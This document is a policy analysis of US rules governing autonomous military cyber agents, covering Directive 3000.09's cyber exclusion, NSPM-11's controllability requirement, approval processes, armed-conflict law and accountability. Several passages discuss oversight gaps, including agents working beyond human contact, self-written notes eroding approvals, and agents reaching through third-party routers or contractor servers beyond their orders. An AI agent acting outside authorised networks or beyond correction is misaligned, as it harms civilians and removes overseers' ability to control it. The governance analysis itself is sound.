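The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, as well as less autonomous ones. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its operators intended, it must stop or get further instructions. Most fully autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

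None of this applies to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", which the 2023 edition of the directive excludes. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), an official said that the 2012 original had also excluded cyber systems and that other policies covered them.

The directive doesn't require a human in the loop either, although officials sometimes talk as if it did. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who cited the directive to support the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the 2012 edition contained no such requirement, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out, and the 2023 edition kept the looser standard of "appropriate" judgment.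 Eubank's statement that all of ARCYBER's work is human-in-the-loop therefore describes the command's own practice, which it could change without violating the directive.

The exclusion may not last. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum didn't mention the exclusion. On 13 August, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives, still showed the January 2023 edition with no changes. It is unclear whether the department has updated the directive since then.

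### What the exclusion leaves out

| What the directive requires of other autonomous weapons | What its absence means for a cyber agent |
| --- | --- |
| Human judgment over the use of force | The directive sets no minimum for a person's part in choosing targets |
| Realistic tests against an enemy who adapts | A test against a recorded or scripted defender could be enough |
| Limits on time and area | The directive doesn't require an expiry time or a list of permitted networks |
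| Two rounds of senior approval | Less senior officials may decide |
| A new review if the algorithms, missions or targets change substantially | Retraining doesn't trigger a senior review |

Deleting the exclusion wouldn't bring every agent under those rules, though. The directive separately excludes systems that aren't weapons, which probably covers an agent that searches the Army's own logs. An agent that disables an enemy's server might still avoid the senior review, because the directive exempts some autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The Pentagon would have to decide whether shutting down a server counts as non-lethal when a hospital may depend on it.

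The 2026 CSIS paper *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would close a gap in the rules for software that directs missiles or drones, but to cover cyber agents, the Pentagon would also have to remove the exclusion.

Some broader rules do apply. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which the directive reproduces, require the department to be able to deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways. NSPM-11 goes further and requires all AI adopted by national security agencies to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. This requirement is hard to reconcile with ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents may have to work where nobody can reach them. The Army could argue that a built-in time limit is enough control, but a time limit doesn't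 let anybody correct an agent before the time runs out.

### Who may order an operation?

The basic law on military cyber operations is section 394 of title 10 of the US Code, which Congress expanded in 2018. It requires the secretary of defense to prepare for such operations and to conduct them when properly authorised. It also affirms that they can take place outside open hostilities, and it treats clandestine ones as traditional military activities. Clandestine operations might otherwise count as covert action, which requires a written finding by the president.

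The president can authorise a cyber operation or delegate the decision. A classified 2018 memorandum, NSPM-13, made delegation easier. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, said in 2020 that it let the president give the secretary of defense well-defined authority for time-sensitive operations. The Biden administration reportedly revised the policy in 2022. The text is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it addresses AI agents or how far down the chain of command the authority can be delegated.

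Section 395 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation. Section 396 requires regular reports to them on the legal reviews of cyber capabilities intended as weapons. An attacking agent should therefore get a legal review even though the directive doesn't cover it.

An order to attack normally identifies a target and an intended effect. If an agent chooses its own route to the target, the order would also have to cover the machines along the way. An order to disable an air-defence server doesn't clearly authorise the agent to alter a telephone company's router to get there.

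Defending the Army's own network is legally much simpler. Commanders already have authority over it, and its users accept monitoring when they log in. Military doctrine calls this work "internal defensive measures". Defence that reaches into other people's systems without their permission is called "response actions" and needs orders more like those for an attack.

A defensive agent could find it hard to stay within that boundary. If an intruder reaches the division's shipment database through a contractor's server, the agent can block the connection at the Army's end. But it would need the contractor's permission or a different authority to delete the intruder's program from the contractor's server, even if it had a working password. The harness should therefore enforce the boundary.

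Monitoring also raises privacy questions. Dotterrer and colleagues ask how much an agent should collect from the operators it works with, and what should protect civilian data it comes across. They find no answers in current regulation. That conclusion seems too strong for the Army's own network, where the login notice covers security monitoring. But the notice leaves unclear whether the task force may train later agents on the data that earlier ones collected.

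### Approving software that changes

Before software runs on a military network, an official has to accept its security risks in a formal decision called an authority to operate. The system's owner first works out how much harm a breach would do, then chooses and installs protections to match. Assessors test the protections, the official decides, and monitoring continues afterwards. In September 2025, after criticising this process for relying on checklists, the Pentagon announced a replacement with more automation and continuous monitoring.

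Continuous monitoring suits agents better than an approval that may go unexamined for years. But the authorisation mainly covers whether software exposes the network to attack, so an agent could pass easily and still be a bad analyst. ARCYBER therefore also needs the job qualification record, which is supposed to test the agent's analysis.

It is also unclear which changes should require a new approval. New model weights or a new tool would ordinarily count as a change to the software, but a note the agent wrote to itself looks more like data. Requiring approval for every note would prevent the agent from learning from corrections, while exempting all notes would let the official's decision gradually go out of date.

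The most practical answer is probably to approve the agent's limits separately from its behaviour. The official would set which accounts, tools and networks the agent could use and how many actions it could take, and the harness would enforce those limits whatever the agent's notes contained. Changes within the limits would trigger automatic tests, while any change to the limits would go back to the official. American regulators similarly let makers of medical devices get certain kinds of future change approved in advance. The agent could still make bad decisions within its limits, so the limits would have to be tight enough for the Army to tolerate those decisions.

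NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement covers a vendor's update, but not changes that result from an agent's own work.

A second memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, reorganised cybersecurity governance for national security systems a week later. According to the National Law Review, it makes the standards of NIST, the government's standards institute, the normal baseline. It also lets the director of the National Security Agency issue binding emergency directives requiring immediate changes. For example, if someone found a serious flaw in the software connecting agents to their tools, the director could order an immediate fix. The Army would then need to identify quickly which of its agents used it and have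 people ready to do those agents' work.

### The 2026 push for faster adoption

In January 2026 the Pentagon launched its AI Acceleration Strategy, which aims for an "AI-first" force. According to a U.S. Army article on Army Cyber Command's data tools, the directive is to "eliminate bureaucratic blockers" and put AI into every domain. The strategy gives commanders a reason to speed up approvals, but it doesn't authorize them to attack a network, and the legal limits on doing so still apply.

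Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered on 9 January that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Vendors' terms of use had been another possible limit on what an agent could do. The Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March after it refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. If vendors can't set such limits, more depends on the law and the military's own rules. This may matter less for ARCYBER's agents, since the command has avoided commercial frontier models.

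NSPM-11 ordered several documents that could fill the gaps. A policy on governing AI in national security systems was due by 3 September, along with a classified annex. Standard methods for testing such AI were due for White House review by 3 October. It isn't publicly clear whether the agencies met those deadlines, and some of the documents may be secret.

Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports on one relevant piece of Pentagon guidance, the rules for "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on 8 September. They cover using AI to develop software rather than letting an agent operate on a network, though the two could overlap when an agent writes a script and runs it during a hunt.

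Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in June about the risks of rewriting Directive 3000.09 quickly, especially if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 edition, was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. But he also said it could be useful for Congress to write the human role into law.

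### The defence bill

Congress may do so in the annual defence bill for 2027, which was still not law in early December 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two versions in October, when the full House had passed its version but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's.

The Senate committee's text is much more demanding than the House version, which, according to the Arms Control Association, would only require the Pentagon to update its directive. The Senate text would require autonomous weapons and military AI to allow supervision and intervention, provide a fail-safe for manual control and keep records of how they selected targets. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository would be useful for cyber agents because near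 misses could show how an agent behaves before it does any damage.

The published accounts don't make clear whether the Senate's rules would cover cyber agents. The bill would write the directive's review process into law, and if it also copied the directive's scope, cyberspace would still be excluded. Another provision, according to NOTUS, would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment. That could cover cyberattacks, depending on how the bill defines an attack, but the text doesn't specify what that judgment should involve.

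In the same text, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The text would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that they work, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The office would then struggle to test more systems properly, particularly agents that need retesting each time they change.

A separate provision catalogued by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09. The notices wouldn't cover cyber agents as long as the directive excludes them, because they don't need a waiver.

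### The law of armed conflict

An agent used in a war has to operate within the law of armed conflict, whatever the Pentagon's directives exclude. The law puts duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks, so the practical question is whether they can meet those duties through an agent. Three of the duties matter most here:

- Distinction. Attackers may target military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. A server that supports both an air-defence unit and a power company can be a military objective, so an agent can't decide by looking only for military files.
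- Proportionality. Attackers must not go ahead if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The agent might find out what else the server does, but the network may hold no record of the clinic that loses power when it stops.
- Precautions. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. When an agent is out of contact, only the agent can call off the attack, so planners might limit such missions to targets whose use is unlikely to change.

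Lawyers disagree about when a cyber operation counts as an "attack". The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by an international group of experts at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre, limits the term to operations that could reasonably be expected to injure people or damage objects. Most of the experts accepted that disabling a machine counts if repairing it requires replacing physical parts, and some would have gone further. Most also thought that data isn't an "object", so deleting a civilian company's records might not count. The International Committee of the Red Cross interprets the term more broadly and holds that disabling a computer can be an attack even without physical damage. An agent's operators would have to choose an interpretation before launch, because the choice determines which actions need the full set of checks.

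The law relies on human reasoning, and Dotterrer and colleagues ask how anyone can assure compliance if no person is doing the reasoning. But they also argue, citing research by one of their own team, that AI doesn't always need a human in the loop to act in the spirit of the law. They add that agents could avoid mistakes people make under stress. However, acting in the spirit of the law is a lower standard than complying with it, and an agent unaffected by stress can still attack a hospital if it has the wrong information.

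The law of armed conflict has little to do with most of ARCYBER's defensive work. Isolating an Army laptop, for example, isn't an attack on anyone. Many offensive cyber operations also take place outside armed conflict, where the law doesn't formally apply, but Pentagon policy requires forces to act consistently with the law's basic principles in all military operations.

### Who answers for a mistake?

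The Pentagon holds people responsible for the lawful use of AI, specifically "the human operator and the chain of command", according to the official who spoke to NOTUS. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* discusses the same approach in NSPM-11, which relies on the chain of command instead of outside regulators. Allies use different wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American standard with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's rule that "clear human responsibility shall apply".

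Scholars disagree about whether a person can fairly be held responsible when nobody foresaw what the machine would do. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for a choice neither of them controlled, and pointless to blame the machine. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher responded to such concerns in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013), arguing that a person always decides to use the weapon and can be held to account for using it unlawfully. Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even if no individual committed a crime.

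Schmitt and Thurnher's answer works well for recklessness, because a court can examine an officer's decision to send an untested agent into a hospital's network. It works less well if the officer relied on good tests and the agent failed in a way the tests hadn't revealed. The doctrine of command responsibility doesn't easily cover that case, because it makes commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes, and an agent can't commit a crime. Crootof's proposal handles the case better, since victims could get compensation without proving that anybody meant to harm them, but it would do less to make an individual officer careful.

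Even if everyone agrees that a person is responsible for what an agent does, it may be hard to say which person. The task force built the agent, a board approved its permissions, an officer launched it and an analyst may have accepted its findings. The Army could make one person responsible for each mission, but that person would need the power to refuse the mission. Investigators would also need a record of the agent's inputs and actions, so the Senate's proposed record-keeping could matter as much as its wording on human judgment.

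### The questions Pugh left open

When Brandon Pugh described Project Griffin in August, he said there were "different levels of policy and legal questions" about letting its agents respond by themselves, according to AFCEA, but he didn't list them. On the Army's own machines, most of the difficult questions are probably about policy, such as who may approve a type of response in advance and who has to explain a wrong one. The legal questions become harder where the Army's network connects to a contractor's server or a shared cloud service.

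The Army doesn't appear to have said since then which responses Griffin's agents may make without asking.
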